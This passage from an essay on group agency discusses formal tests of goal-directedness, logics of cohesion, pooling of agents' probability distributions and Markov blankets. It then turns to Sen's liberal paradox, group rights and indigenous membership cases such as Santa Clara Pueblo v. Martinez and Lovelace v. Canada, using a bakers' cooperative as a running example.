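The baseline leaves out the intervention, so almost any model that includes it should do better. The network is also very flexible. It takes the changes in all 1,000 citizens' tastes as input and outputs one number, α, for each country. The country's pollution is *q* = α/2 − δ*Q*, where δ is a constant that the researchers estimate beforehand. For any five pollution levels, there are five values of α that reproduce them exactly, so the network could in principle learn any predictable voting rule, including one that no sensible agent would follow. A fairer comparison would be with an equally flexible model that contains no agents.

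The random dictator fails the test because the country's goals change with every draw, and the next dictator can't be predicted from the citizens' tastes. Between draws, the country pursues the chosen citizen's goals quite coherently. A country with one permanent dictator would pass easily, as would a cooperative that one baker had taken over from inside. The test therefore can't distinguish a group agent from an individual who controls a group.

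To apply the test to a real bakery, someone would first have to know who the individual agents are and what they want. Kenton and colleagues propose finding this out through interventions. One can test whether a mouse cares about cheese by changing where the cheese is likely to be and seeing whether the mouse changes its route. One can then test whether it cares about slippery ground for its own sake by breaking the link between where the mouse ends up and whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then ignores the slipperiness, it cared only because slipperiness affected whether it got cheese. But their proof that the method finds the right agents rests on five assumptions, including that every agent always makes the best choice for its goals, which few real bakers would do.

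*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a further problem. Kenton and colleagues' method identifies an agent in a causal model if the modeller draws the mechanisms as separate variables, but not in essentially the same model if the modeller leaves them out. Jørgensen and colleagues' test also uses mechanism variables, so its result may depend on how the modeller draws the diagram too.

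### Do the members help one another?

A model that predicts what a group will do may give no clue to who contributed. Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, works from the members upwards and explains what a group brings about by the help that its parts give one another. One member, *i*, successfully assists another, *j*, if *j* tries to achieve a result and *i* sees to it that the result follows if *j* tries. With *E* for "brings about", *A* for "tries to bring about" and φ for the result:

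[*i* : *j*]φ = *E*ᵢ(*A*ⱼφ → φ) and *A*ⱼφ

A cohesion network is a map of which parts of the group have to help which. It must involve every member, and it can't include the whole group as a part, since that would make the explanation circular. When three people lift a piano, for instance, each tries, and each sees to it that the piano goes up if the other two try. In the comic strip *Peanuts*, Lucy holds a football for Charlie Brown to kick and usually pulls it away at the last moment. Charlie tries, but Lucy doesn't see to it that he succeeds if he tries, so they never kick the ball together.

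Troquard's logic of group agency is useful for assigning responsibility within a gang or a consortium. In most earlier logics of this kind, if a group does something, then either every larger group that contains it does it too, or none does. Troquard's logic imposes neither rule. Every statement about a group also reduces to statements about individuals, which makes the logic decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given formula is a theorem.

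The logic's definition of trying is too strict for a cooperative. A group tries only if all its members try, so two bakers who oppose a new oven can prevent the cooperative from even trying to buy one. Troquard concedes that this definition is probably too simple and allows for others. The logic also covers single acts, and three people who lift a piano together needn't have any way of deciding what to do next.

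### Does every member gain by joining?

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) examines when all the members of a group are better off inside it. The paper is about the parts of a neural network, but the mathematics applies to any members whose wishes take the form of probabilities. In this theory, an agent is a probability distribution that favours the outcomes the agent wants to bring about. For example, two bakers, Ana and Ben, might both want their bakery's loaf of the day to be sourdough on 90% of days, but Ana wants rye on 8% and spelt on 2%, while Ben wants rye on 2% and spelt on 8%.

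There are two common ways to combine such distributions, with a weight β for each member and weights that add up to one:

- The linear pool takes the average: *P*(*o*) = Σ βᵢ*P*ᵢ(*o*).
- The logarithmic pool multiplies: *P*(*o*) = (1/*Z*) Π *P*ᵢ(*o*)^βᵢ, where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one.

The linear pool amounts to drawing a member by lot and following that member's wishes, which is the random dictator again. The logarithmic pool gives each member with a positive weight a veto, because if any of them assigns an outcome probability zero, the group does too.

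Members score each outcome by the logarithm of the probability they gave it. The welfare gap is a member's expected score under the group's distribution minus the expected score under their own:

Δᵢ = E_P[log *P*ᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log *P*ᵢ]

A member with a positive gap gains by joining. On her own, Ana expects 0.08 ln 0.08 + 0.02 ln 0.02 + 0.90 ln 0.90 = −0.375. For the equal-weight logarithmic pool, rye and spelt each get √(0.08 × 0.02) = 0.04 and sourdough gets 0.90. Dividing each by their total, 0.98, gives the probabilities in the table.

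| | Rye | Spelt | Sourdough | Ana's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.900 | −0.375 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.918 | −0.360 |
| Linear pool | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.900 | −0.417 |

Ben's scores are the same by symmetry, so both gain under the logarithmic pool and lose under the linear one. They gain because they agree on the favourite, sourdough, and differ only over the unlikely options. Multiplying their probabilities shrinks the share of any option that only one of them likes, which raises sourdough's share.

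With only two outcomes, this can't happen. If member *i* gives the first outcome probability *x*ᵢ and the group gives it *x*, the gap is (*x* − *x*ᵢ) log(*x*ᵢ/(1 − *x*ᵢ)). When two members differ, the logarithmic pool puts *x* between their probabilities. If both favour sourdough over rye, the one who favours it more strongly loses, because the group gives sourdough a lower probability than that member does. If they favour different loaves, both lose, because the group gives each member's favourite a lower probability than that member does.

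Linear pooling can't benefit every member, regardless of the number of outcomes. Lee and colleagues show that the gap for each member equals *H*(*P*ᵢ) − *H*(*P*) − KL(*P*‖*P*ᵢ), where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and KL measures how far the group's distribution is from the member's and is never negative. Linear pooling averages the members' distributions, and when these differ, the result has higher entropy than the members' distributions have on average. The weighted average of the gaps is therefore negative, so at least one member must lose.

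With three or more outcomes, every member can gain under logarithmic pooling, but this isn't guaranteed. Some sets of members can't all gain, whatever their weights. Even when every member gains, the members' own members may not. For example, a union may gain by joining a federation while one of its branches loses. Lee and colleagues also prove that any agent that gives every outcome a nonzero probability is the logarithmic pool of as many different members as one likes. So the fact that something can be mathematically divided into members is no evidence that it has any.

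The score is a strange measure of what Ana wants, because she gains from the logarithmic pool even though her rye appears about half as often as she would like. If someone forced the bakery to make only sourdough, her expected score would rise to ln 0.90 = −0.105, far better than she does alone. The score rewards more sourdough despite her wish for some rye, so a higher score can't be treated as her consent. It can't establish group agency either, since a company can remain an agent even though a worker who joined only to avoid starvation may lose by belonging to it.

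### Can a Markov blanket pick out a group?

All these tests require someone to decide in advance who might belong to the group. A Markov blanket, a boundary through which all influence between inside and outside passes, might seem to avoid this. *The nature of beliefs and believing* describes how to draw a blanket around several agents. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) suggests that social groups and colonies could have blankets that regulate their collective behavior.

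Markov blankets are too common to identify a group agent on their own. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) assumes that anything an observer can distinguish from the rest of a system has one. In a causal diagram, one can find a blanket for any set of variables, even an arbitrary set such as the working hours of the four bakers with winter birthdays. If blankets also nest, each baker, the night shift, the cooperative and the whole street may all have one, and nothing in the statistics identifies the cooperative as the agent.

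Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, distinguish two meanings of "Markov blanket". Pearl blankets are tools for analysing a model, while Friston blankets are supposed to be real boundaries. Research supports the use of Pearl blankets, but they settle few philosophical questions. Friston blankets could settle more, but only with strong theoretical assumptions. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, doubt that the distinction is so sharp. A modeller can add features of real boundaries, such as the processes by which a living thing produces its own boundary. That seems right, but then identifying the agent depends in large part on the added features.

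Groups also change over time. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) points out that a well-known simulation by the neuroscientist Karl Friston finds a blanket at each moment but gives no reason to think successive blankets belong to the same thing. The simulation also has no method for blankets that collide, which is roughly what happens when a bakery merges with a café. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) allows blankets to move so that they can cover flames and organisms. This helps track a boundary once someone has decided what to track. A blanket can show where influence passes into and out of a group, but tests like Jørgensen and colleagues' are needed to determine whether the group has goals.

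### Does predictive success give a group moral standing?

If it did, the actor-critic program would have moral standing, since it passes the test exactly. But the program has only two actions and two states and is little more than a few lines of arithmetic, so it's hard to believe that deleting it would wrong anyone.

McMahon (1995), in *The Ontological and Moral Status of Organizations*, argues that whether organisations exist over and above their members should depend on which theories in social science explain the most. But even if the best theory treats organisations as persons, he argues, only individual humans can have rights and duties. This goes further than normative individualism, the view that groups matter morally only through their effects on individuals. As worded, it would also deny rights to animals, so something other than being human probably has to explain why Ana has rights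 that the cooperative lacks.

Predicting a group's behaviour could not settle whether the group is conscious, because it might act just as a rational agent would and feel nothing. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2018) tentatively argues that group agents have no experiences, drawing on a theory that ties consciousness to how much a system integrates information. *What it might be like to be a group agent* replies that groups could in principle integrate information in the way the theory requires.

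An organisation may have some of a person's claims without having all of them. Lovett and Riedener (2021), in *Group Agents and Moral Status*, observe that organisations have no right to vote or to life, but that people can owe them gratitude and be obliged to keep promises to them. They argue that neither the members' features nor the organisation's can explain this pattern alone. On this view, a café that has promised to buy twenty loaves a day from the bakers' cooperative may owe it to the cooperative to do so, but the bakers violate no right to life if they vote to close it.

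## Can a group decide as one and still leave each member a private sphere?

The natural arrangement for a bakers' cooperative is to give each baker the last word on their own medical records and put everything else, such as the ovens, to a vote. But even a modest arrangement like this can conflict with something all the members agree on.

### Sen's liberal paradox

People often complain that majority voting is illiberal because it can override choices that should be private, such as the colour of your own walls. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen showed that private choices can clash with unanimous preferences as well as with majorities.

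Sen's example has two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Either one of them reads it or neither does. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather suffer through it than see Lewd corrupted. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy Prude's discomfort at having to read it even more.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
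|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

If the choice is between Lewd reading the book and nobody reading it, a liberal will say that Lewd should decide, so Lewd reading it beats nobody reading it. If the choice is between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, Prude should decide, so nobody reading it beats Prude reading it. Both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. Each of the three outcomes therefore loses to one of the others, and society has no best option.

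Sen proved that a rule for ranking outcomes will sometimes produce a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, if it works for any preferences people might have, follows every unanimous preference (the Pareto principle), and gives each of at least two people the final say over at least one pair of outcomes.

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that this misdescribes rights. In his view, people exercise their rights first, which rules out some outcomes, and the group can choose only among those that remain. That's closer to how most people think of rights, but it avoids the circle only by letting rights override a unanimous preference. For example, if Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, both would have preferred that Prude read it instead.

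Defining freedom differently does not help either. Pettit defends a republican idea of freedom, on which people are free if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, argues that this idea has nearly the same formal structure as Sen's condition and leads to a version of the same paradox.

### The theorem for judgments

Dietrich and List (2007), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, extend the result from rankings to judgments on connected propositions and derive Sen's theorem as a special case. For example, suppose an insurer offers the bakery cooperative a discount only if it can see the medical records of both Ana and Ben, who each have a history of back trouble. Ana wants to send both records, Ben wants to send neither, and each of the other seven members agrees with one of them. All nine think it would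 be pointless to send just one.

| | Send Ana's record? | Send Ben's record? | Both or neither? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | no | no | yes |
| Who settles it | Ana | Ben | everyone agrees |
| The cooperative | yes | no | yes |

The last row is contradictory because it requires the cooperative to send Ana's record, keep Ben's, and treat the two alike. To resolve the contradiction, the cooperative has to overrule Ana, overrule Ben, or reject a judgment that all nine bakers share.

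Dietrich and List place three conditions on the aggregation rule:

- Universal domain: members may hold any consistent views, as in List and Pettit's theorem.
- Minimal rights: at least two members each have the last word on at least one proposition and its negation.
- Unanimity: the group accepts whatever every member accepts.

By the theorem, if the agenda is connected, no rule that meets all three conditions always gives the group consistent judgments. An agenda is connected, roughly, if for any two propositions on it, some answer to one conflicts with some answer to the other once the group accepts certain further propositions that are compatible with each answer separately. For example, "send Ana's record" and "don't send Ben's" are compatible until the group accepts "both or neither".

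The proof follows the table. Suppose one member alone decides *P* and another alone decides *Q*. Because the agenda is connected, there is an answer *P*\* to the first question, an answer *Q*\* to the second, and a set *Y* of other propositions that is consistent with each of *P*\* and *Q*\* but not with both together. Let the first member accept *P*\* and *Y*, let the second accept *Q*\* and *Y*, and let everyone else adopt one of these two positions. Universal domain allows this. The group must then accept *P*\* because of the first member's right, *Q*\* because of the second's, and *Y* by unanimity, but these are inconsistent.

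This result is harder to escape than the discursive dilemma, because its proof doesn't assume anonymity or systematicity, or require the group to have a view on everything. Giving some members special authority doesn't help, because that authority causes the problem.

The theorem also holds for subgroups, even if a subgroup decides an issue only when its members all agree. Dietrich and List's example is a committee on climate change. Half its members are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions exceed some threshold, and the other half on whether exceeding it would cause global warming. The first half judge that emissions are above the threshold but deny that this would cause warming. The second half judge that exceeding the threshold would cause warming but deny that emissions are that high. If the committee defers to each half on its own subject, it has to conclude that there will be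 global warming, which every member rejects.

### What each way out costs

One solution is to give members rights only over issues that don't bear on one another. Dietrich and List imagine people who each live on their own Robinson Crusoe island. The bakers could get closer to this by buying nine separate insurance policies, so nothing would depend on whether Ana's and Ben's choices matched. But they would lose the group discount, and people often form groups to get benefits that depend on what the others do.

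The paradox also disappears if at least one member defers to the others on their own matters. Suppose Clara, another baker, thinks that Ana's record should go because Ana thinks so, and that Ben's should stay because Ben thinks so. To be consistent, Clara has to reject "both or neither". The judgment is then no longer unanimous, and the cooperative can drop it. In Dietrich and List's proof, the group adopts all of the deferring member's judgments, which would give Clara a great deal of influence over the ovens as well. A group also can't count on having a member like Clara. Among people like Lewd and Prude, she would have to want each of them to read whatever they wanted.

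A tolerant member can also prevent the conflict, by having no opinion on matters where a deferring member would adopt a colleague's. If Clara's judgments are compatible with anything her colleagues might decide about their own records, she can't insist on "both or neither", so again there is no unanimous judgment to respect. This works only if the members' rights don't conflict with one another, as they would if two people had the last word on the same record. Tolerance can still leave the group without an answer, because if Ben can't make up his mind about his own record, the cooperative has no view on it either.

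When nobody is deferential or tolerant, the group has to decide whether rights or unanimity come first. Sen later argued for overruling unanimous preferences in some cases, and one defence is that those preferences may rest on a disregard for other people's rights. This defence fits Lewd and Prude, who both have strong feelings about what the other reads, but it fits the bakers less well, since they want both records or neither because one alone would be useless.

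If unanimity comes first, rights have to give way when they conflict with it. This can harm Ben even though he is one of those who agree. He agreed only that the records should go together or not at all, and the cooperative could use that agreement to send his record against his will. Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees, whose proposal Dietrich and List discuss, suggest making some rights harder to override than others. The cooperative would then need a stronger reason to release a medical record than to change someone's shift.

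For experts, the choice is partly factual, though no test of accuracy can settle how much the bakers' privacy is worth. The climate committee should want whichever method is more likely to be right, which depends on how competent its members are outside their specialities and how independent their judgments are.

The bakers could also settle for protections, which are weaker than having the last word on their own records. A protection lets Ben keep his record private, but it doesn't entitle Ana to have hers sent. The cooperative can then send neither record, which crosses nobody's boundary and respects the unanimous judgment. This seems the best solution for most of what people mean by a private sphere.

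It doesn't always work, though. Suppose the insurer will renew the policy only if either Ana or Ben has a medical examination. Everyone agrees that one of them must be examined, but Ana thinks it should be Ben and Ben thinks it should be Ana. If each can refuse, the cooperative can't decide who it will be without overriding one of them.

### Does the group have claims of its own?

So far we have considered only the members' claims. If the cooperative has claims too, a baker who insists on privacy might be wronging the cooperative as well as disappointing eight colleagues.

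List and Pettit's normative individualism implies that this can't happen. In *Group Agency*, they hold that something is good only if it is good for individual humans or other sentient beings. They still think the law should grant rights to group agents. According to *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* (2012), they think these rights should be more limited than those of individuals. The bakery's right to own ovens, for example, exists because it is useful to bakers, customers and lenders. If the bakery had no members, customers or creditors left, only a forgotten bank account, and the state took the money, it would be hard to say whom the state had wronged.

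Collins, in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, separates the question of whether a right belongs to the group, rather than being a bundle of its members' rights, from the question of whether the group's own moral importance justifies the right. A company's right to buy property can belong to the company even if the only reason for granting it is that people benefit. Lovett and Riedener similarly base their view that people can owe promises to organisations on individuals' interest in taking part in successful groups.

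Collins argues that groups also have a few rights justified by their own importance, and the argument starts with blame. List and Pettit hold that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. Collins replies that a complex machine could meet these conditions, but blaming it would make no sense because it can't feel remorse. So if companies deserve blame, they must be able to feel something like remorse, and they can do so only through their members.

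On this account, a member's feeling counts as the group's if the member has it because of their role, while acting within that role, and takes up the group's point of view. Collins gives the example of a university that falls in the rankings. A lecturer who privately doesn't care about rankings may still feel humiliated as a member of staff, and Collins attributes this humiliation to the university. The university therefore has a claim against people who shame it gratuitously. A member's hunger doesn't usually count as the group's, since few jobs require anyone to be hungry.

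Humiliation involves beliefs and concerns as well as an experience. If those beliefs and concerns are the university's, Collins argues, the emotion as a whole is the university's too. The obvious objection is that this counts one feeling twice, but Collins accepts that there is only one experience and that it occurs in the lecturer.

That isn't convincing. If humiliation matters morally because of how it feels, it matters to the person who feels it, wherever the concerns behind it come from. Collins points to the philosopher Carol Rovane's view that the parts of a human life devoted to a group belong to the group agent rather than to the person, although the argument doesn't depend on it. This view would be alarming for members, because if Ana's working hours belonged to the cooperative in this sense, a humiliating search of her bag at work would be something the cooperative did to itself.

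Frank Hindriks is more cautious in *How Autonomous Are Collective Agents?* (2014). To hold a company responsible for wrongdoing, we have to accept that it is autonomous enough to form moral judgments and act on them. But many philosophers think that people have rights because they are autonomous. A company autonomous enough to blame would then seem to have all the rights of a person, including a vote and a right not to be owned, which few people would accept. Those who want to blame companies but deny them rights therefore need to explain what else people have that gives them rights, and those who would give companies rights need to explain the limits of those rights. Sentience is the most plausible answer to both, and it supports List and Pettit's view unless groups can feel.

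### When the group's claim conflicts with a member's

Suppose again that the bakers vote seven to two to give an insurer everyone's medical records. A normative individualist would weigh the seven bakers' savings against the two bakers' privacy. The cooperative's interest in cheap insurance would add nothing, because it consists of those same savings. Collins would allow the cooperative a small claim if the two bakers' refusal somehow humiliated it. But Collins also thinks that individuals' rights probably matter more in such conflicts, so this claim would be unlikely to override the two bakers' privacy.

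Individualism may protect members less than its name suggests. Even if only individuals' interests count, seven people's savings can together outweigh two people's privacy. Protecting the two requires a further premise that some interests, such as control over one's medical records, can't be outweighed by adding up other people's gains. Sen's condition includes such a premise by giving people the final say over private matters, but it doesn't specify which matters are private.

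It can also be unclear whose interests a group's rights protect. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the US Supreme Court let a family-owned chain of craft shops leave certain contraceptives out of its employees' health insurance because the owners objected on religious grounds. In *A Defense of Individualism in the Age of Corporate Rights*, Rafanelli (2017) criticises the decision, arguing that even if corporations are agents, their moral rights derive from those of their individual members and are therefore more limited. But the Court's majority also appealed to individuals, reasoning that a company's religious freedom protects the people who own and run it. Both sides can agree that the company's rights come from people and still disagree about whether the owners' beliefs should limit what employees receive.

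A group's claim can outweigh a member's even though it is derivative. If Ana wants to sell the sourdough recipe, the cooperative is justified in stopping her because eight other people's livelihoods depend on keeping it secret. But that doesn't justify reading her private messages in case she is planning a sale. A group can have a strong claim to keep its recipe from outsiders and only a weak claim to control its members' lives. The philosopher Will Kymlicka draws roughly this distinction between external protections and internal restrictions.

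## What may a group demand of its members, and what of outsiders?

Kymlicka distinguishes internal restrictions from external protections to work out which rights a liberal state should give its cultural minorities, such as indigenous peoples. An internal restriction limits the freedom of a group's own members, usually to suppress dissent. A law that let a church fine members for missing services would be an internal restriction. An external protection shields the group from the larger society's decisions, as a law that reserved land for an indigenous people would.

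### Why Kymlicka treats them differently

Chandran Kukathas's *Multiculturalism as Fairness* (1997) discusses Kymlicka's *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). Kymlicka holds that liberals can accept external protections that make groups more equal, but should reject internal restrictions on members' right to "question and revise traditional authorities and practices".

Kymlicka's first reason is freedom. People choose how to live from the options their culture offers through its language, schools and other institutions, so losing that culture makes them less free. The same reason counts against internal restrictions. If a culture matters because it lets people choose, a group can't appeal to its culture's value to stop members from choosing.

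The second reason is equality. A majority can keep its language and institutions going just by winning votes and buying land, while a minority can be outvoted and outbid. Special rights make up for that disadvantage.

McDonald (1996), in *Regrouping in Defence of Minority Rights*, is not fully convinced that freedom depends on having one's own culture, since people could perhaps learn the majority's language and choose from its options. Kymlicka answers that most people have a strong bond to their own culture, whatever the reason. The equality argument seems stronger, because nobody asks members of the majority to give up their culture to have a full range of choices.

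Ordinary individual rights may not be enough to protect a minority. Kymlicka (1998), in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, quotes John A. Macdonald, Canada's first prime minister, who wanted the Métis, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, kept down until they were "swamped by the influx of settlers". A government can use settlement in this way without taking away anyone's vote or freedom of speech. Ethnic Russians in the Baltic republics even defended settling there as part of their human right to move freely within the Soviet Union.

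To resist such policies, minorities ask for reserved land, long waiting periods before newcomers can vote, or schools that teach only in the local language. Western countries limit immigration for much the same reason, so Kymlicka thinks they are hypocritical to call these demands illiberal. That charge doesn't apply to people who favour open borders.

External protections limit outsiders' freedom, so Kymlicka accepts them only where they make groups more equal. A rich majority couldn't use this argument to reserve the best land for itself. He also grants immigrants fewer rights than indigenous peoples and other national minorities, which had their own territory and institutions before a larger state absorbed them. Immigrants can claim exemptions from some laws but not self-government, mainly because most chose to move. Kukathas objects that the line between the two is too rigid. The convicts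 whom Britain sent to Australia and the Africans whom slave traders took to America didn't choose to move.

### Land that nobody outside can take

A rule can both protect a group and restrict it. Canada's Indian Act prevents people outside a band, the Act's term for a First Nation community, from seizing its reserve land to recover a debt. But eCampusOntario's *The Modern Treaty Era* counts this protection among the things that have made it harder for First Nations to raise money from their land. A bank has little reason to accept a plot as security for a loan if it can't take the plot when the borrower stops paying.

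Kymlicka acknowledges in *Multicultural Citizenship* that limits of this kind significantly restrict members' liberty, though they leave basic civil and political rights intact, and he treats the restriction as a by-product of the protection. Even if he is right, the restriction may be greater than the protection requires. If the band owned a lender, for instance, members could borrow against their plots without risking the loss of land to outsiders. It therefore makes sense to ask how much each rule protects the group, how much it burdens members, and whether another rule would protect the group as well while burdening them less.

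Membership rules limit how many people can claim a share of the group's land, but they can also penalise members for their choice of spouse.

### *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*

Santa Clara Pueblo is a tribe in New Mexico that had about 1,200 members living on its reservation in the 1970s. In 1939 its council adopted a rule that the children of men who married outside the tribe were members, but the children of women who did so were not. Two years later Julia Martinez, a member, married a Navajo man. Their children grew up on the reservation, and their daughter Audrey spoke the tribe's language, Tewa, and took part in tribal life. But the children couldn't vote in tribal elections or inherit their mother's home, and they had no right to stay on the reservation after her death.

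Julia and Audrey Martinez sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which forbids tribes to deny anyone under their jurisdiction the equal protection of their laws. The trial court sided with the Pueblo, reasoning that a tribe defines itself through its membership rules and that its people have to live with the results. The appeals court disagreed, finding the rule too recent, and too poor a guide to who was culturally Santa Claran, to justify the discrimination.

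The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1978 without deciding whether the rule was fair. It held that the tribe was immune from the suit and that the Act lets federal courts review a tribe's actions only when the tribe has detained someone. Congress had wanted both to protect individual Indians from their tribal governments and to strengthen tribal self-government, and it had rejected proposals for wider federal review. The Court added that people could enforce their rights in tribal forums. At Santa Clara, however, the council that had made the rule also held judicial power, so anyone who challenged the rule had to bring the challenge to the council.

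Wilson (2022) writes in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* that the court decision of the same name reversed much of the growth in federal courts' power over tribal affairs. About six weeks after that decision, the Ninth Circuit relied on it to dismiss an appeal as to the Crow Tribe in *Stands over Bull v. Crow Tribe of Indians of Montana* (1978). Congress can still authorise suits against tribes.

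The Pueblo's immunity from the federal courts is an external protection, and the council's rule is an internal restriction. The immunity left the rule in place because the only court that was willing to strike it down no longer had the power.

### *Lovelace v. Canada*

Sandra Lovelace grew up on the Tobique Reserve in Canada as a Maliseet Indian. When she married a non-Indian in 1970, she lost her legal status as an Indian and her membership of the band. A man who married a non-Indian lost neither. Parliament had set this rule in the Indian Act, so the band could not have repealed it.

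Canada told the United Nations Human Rights Committee that the law had to define who was an Indian because only Indians could occupy reserve land. It said that in the farming societies of the nineteenth century, non-Indian men had seemed a greater threat to that land than non-Indian women. Canada conceded that the law needed reform but said that Indians disagreed about equal rights. By its figures, an average of 510 Indian women a year married non-Indian men between 1965 and 1978, or roughly 7,000 in total.

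The Committee had noted, when it agreed to hear the complaint, that the Supreme Court of Canada had already upheld the rule in another woman's case, so Lovelace had no remedy in the Canadian courts. Her marriage had broken up, and she had moved back to the reserve with her children. The band council would not give her a house because it gave priority to registered Indians. According to the submission on her behalf, she could stay only because supporters in the tribe had threatened violence if anyone tried to remove her.

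Lovelace relied on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which had bound Canada only since August 1976. In *Sandra Lovelace v. Canada* (1981), the UN Human Rights Committee therefore ruled only on the continuing effects of her loss of status in 1970. Article 27 of the Covenant protects the right of people "belonging" to a minority to enjoy their culture with other members. The Committee held that people normally belong if they were born and brought up on a reserve, have kept their ties with the community and wish to maintain them. Lovelace met these conditions, so the Committee counted her as belonging even though she had lost her status under the Indian Act.

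Article 27 contains no general right to live on a reserve, and the Committee accepted that somebody has to define who may live on one. But a restriction needs a reasonable and objective justification. Lovelace's community existed only on the reserve, and the Committee found that keeping her out was neither reasonable nor necessary to preserve the tribe's identity, so Canada had breached Article 27. The Committee left open whether the rule was also unlawful sex discrimination, though one member, Nejib Bouziri, wrote separately that it was.

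According to the Mulroney Institute, the decision led to a 1985 revision of the Indian Act that let Indigenous women keep their status when they married non-Indigenous men.

### *Dickson v. Vuntut Gwitchin First Nation*

The Vuntut Gwitchin First Nation governs itself from Old Crow, a village in the far north of the Yukon with no all-season road. Its chief and councillors must live on its settlement land or move there within 14 days of their election. Cindy Dickson, a member who wanted to stand for the council, lived about 800 kilometres away in Whitehorse. She couldn't move because her son needed medical care that Old Crow didn't have, iNFOnews reported in *Supreme Court upholds First Nation election requirement, rules that Charter applies*.

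Dickson argued that the rule violated her right to equality under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The First Nation replied that the Charter didn't bind it and that, if it did, section 25 protected the rule. Under that section, Charter rights must not diminish the rights and freedoms of Canada's Aboriginal peoples.

In *Dickson v. Vuntut Gwitchin First Nation* (2024), six of the seven Supreme Court of Canada judges held that the Charter applied to the residency rule. The majority of four found that the rule, on its face, infringed Dickson's equality right. They upheld it under section 25 because it protected "Indigenous difference", meaning interests connected with Aboriginal peoples' distinct cultures, prior occupation of the land, prior sovereignty or part in making treaties. They reasoned that living on the land kept leaders connected to it, and that the rule helped the community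 resist outside forces that draw its citizens away. The other two judges who applied the Charter would have struck the rule down.

Rankin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Supreme Court of Canada applies the Charter to Indigenous government*, describe this as the majority's first framework for section 25. The protection it gives is narrower than the immunity in *Martinez*. A First Nation government must answer a Charter claim in court. To rely on section 25, it must connect its rule to one of those interests, and the section then prevails only if the two rights can't be reconciled.

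The rule in *Dickson* is hard to classify. It restricts only members, but part of its purpose is to protect the community from outside pressure. It doesn't stop anyone from criticising the council, so it is far from the suppression of dissent that worries Kymlicka most. Still, members who live elsewhere have an interest in how the council treats them, and the rule keeps those who can't move from sitting on it. Reserving a seat for members who live elsewhere might have served some of that interest while keeping most of the council in Old Crow.

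### Should the state step in?

The state's courts should not necessarily strike down an internal restriction just because it is unjust. Kymlicka points out that the US Supreme Court helped justify the conquest of Indian tribes, that Indians have had no representation on it, and that its judges may interpret rights in culturally biased ways. Many Indian leaders accept the principles in the Bill of Rights but don't want that court to enforce them. Kymlicka would rather rely on tribes' own courts and constitutions, with international bodies monitoring how tribes treat their members and how states treat tribes. His proposal is attractive, but a tribal forum is a weak check when the council judges its own rules, as at Santa Clara.

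Kukathas would not interfere with a group unless it stops members from leaving. Marlies Galenkamp traces his disagreement with Kymlicka to the value each considers central to liberalism, autonomy for Kymlicka and tolerance for Kukathas. A tolerant state puts up with ways of life that it thinks are bad for the people who live them. Whether those people can realistically leave is a large question in itself.

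The political theorist Susan Moller Okin thought both of them paid too little attention to women. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), she argued that many cultures give men control over women, mostly at home, where outsiders rarely see it. A group can let women vote and hold office and still raise girls to obey. If the state gives such a group more power over family life, it may strengthen men's control. Kymlicka agreed that oppression within the family should count as an internal restriction. That widens the category a good deal and makes it much harder for a court to police.

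Okin's critics worry that intervention may harm the women it is meant to help. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that women rarely gain when the state jails their relatives, since they may lose income and suffer emotionally. Zucker also objects that both Okin and Kukathas treat the state as a bystander, when it has often helped to make these women vulnerable. Lovelace's case supports this objection, because Canada's own law took away her status. The state could start to help by removing discriminatory barriers to welfare and legal aid.

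Ayelet Shachar, a legal scholar, proposes in *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001) that the group and the state share authority over a single subject, an arrangement called joint governance. Family law, for instance, covers status, such as who is married and whose children belong to the group, and property, such as who keeps the house after a divorce. The group could decide status and the state property, so that neither controls the whole subject. If one authority fails to give members a remedy, they can turn to the other on that matter. Each therefore has a reason to treat members well, because it loses some of its power over them if they turn to the other.

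In Santa Clara, joint governance might let the Pueblo decide whether Audrey Martinez was a member while the state made sure that she had somewhere to live. But her mother's home stood on communal land, so if the state let Audrey keep it, a non-member would have a share of what the membership rule was meant to protect. Joint governance works best when a subject can be divided into separate questions, and on a reservation, membership and land often can't be separated.

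### Who decides who is a member?

To apply Kymlicka's distinction, we have to know who is in the group. The Pueblo could say that its rule didn't restrict Audrey Martinez as a member, because she had never been one. *Indigenous Membership and Human Rights* (Gover, 2013) explains that membership is so hard to settle because a people can't govern itself without deciding who belongs to it, but a person may also have a human right to live in their culture with its other members.

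Suppose the bakers' cooperative has a rule that only members can own shares, to stop a supermarket chain from buying it up. The bakers then vote seven to two that anyone who withholds their medical records is no longer a member. The two who refuse have to give up their shares. The share rule hasn't changed, but the majority can now use it against any baker who disagrees with them, and the threat of expulsion may be enough to make bakers comply.

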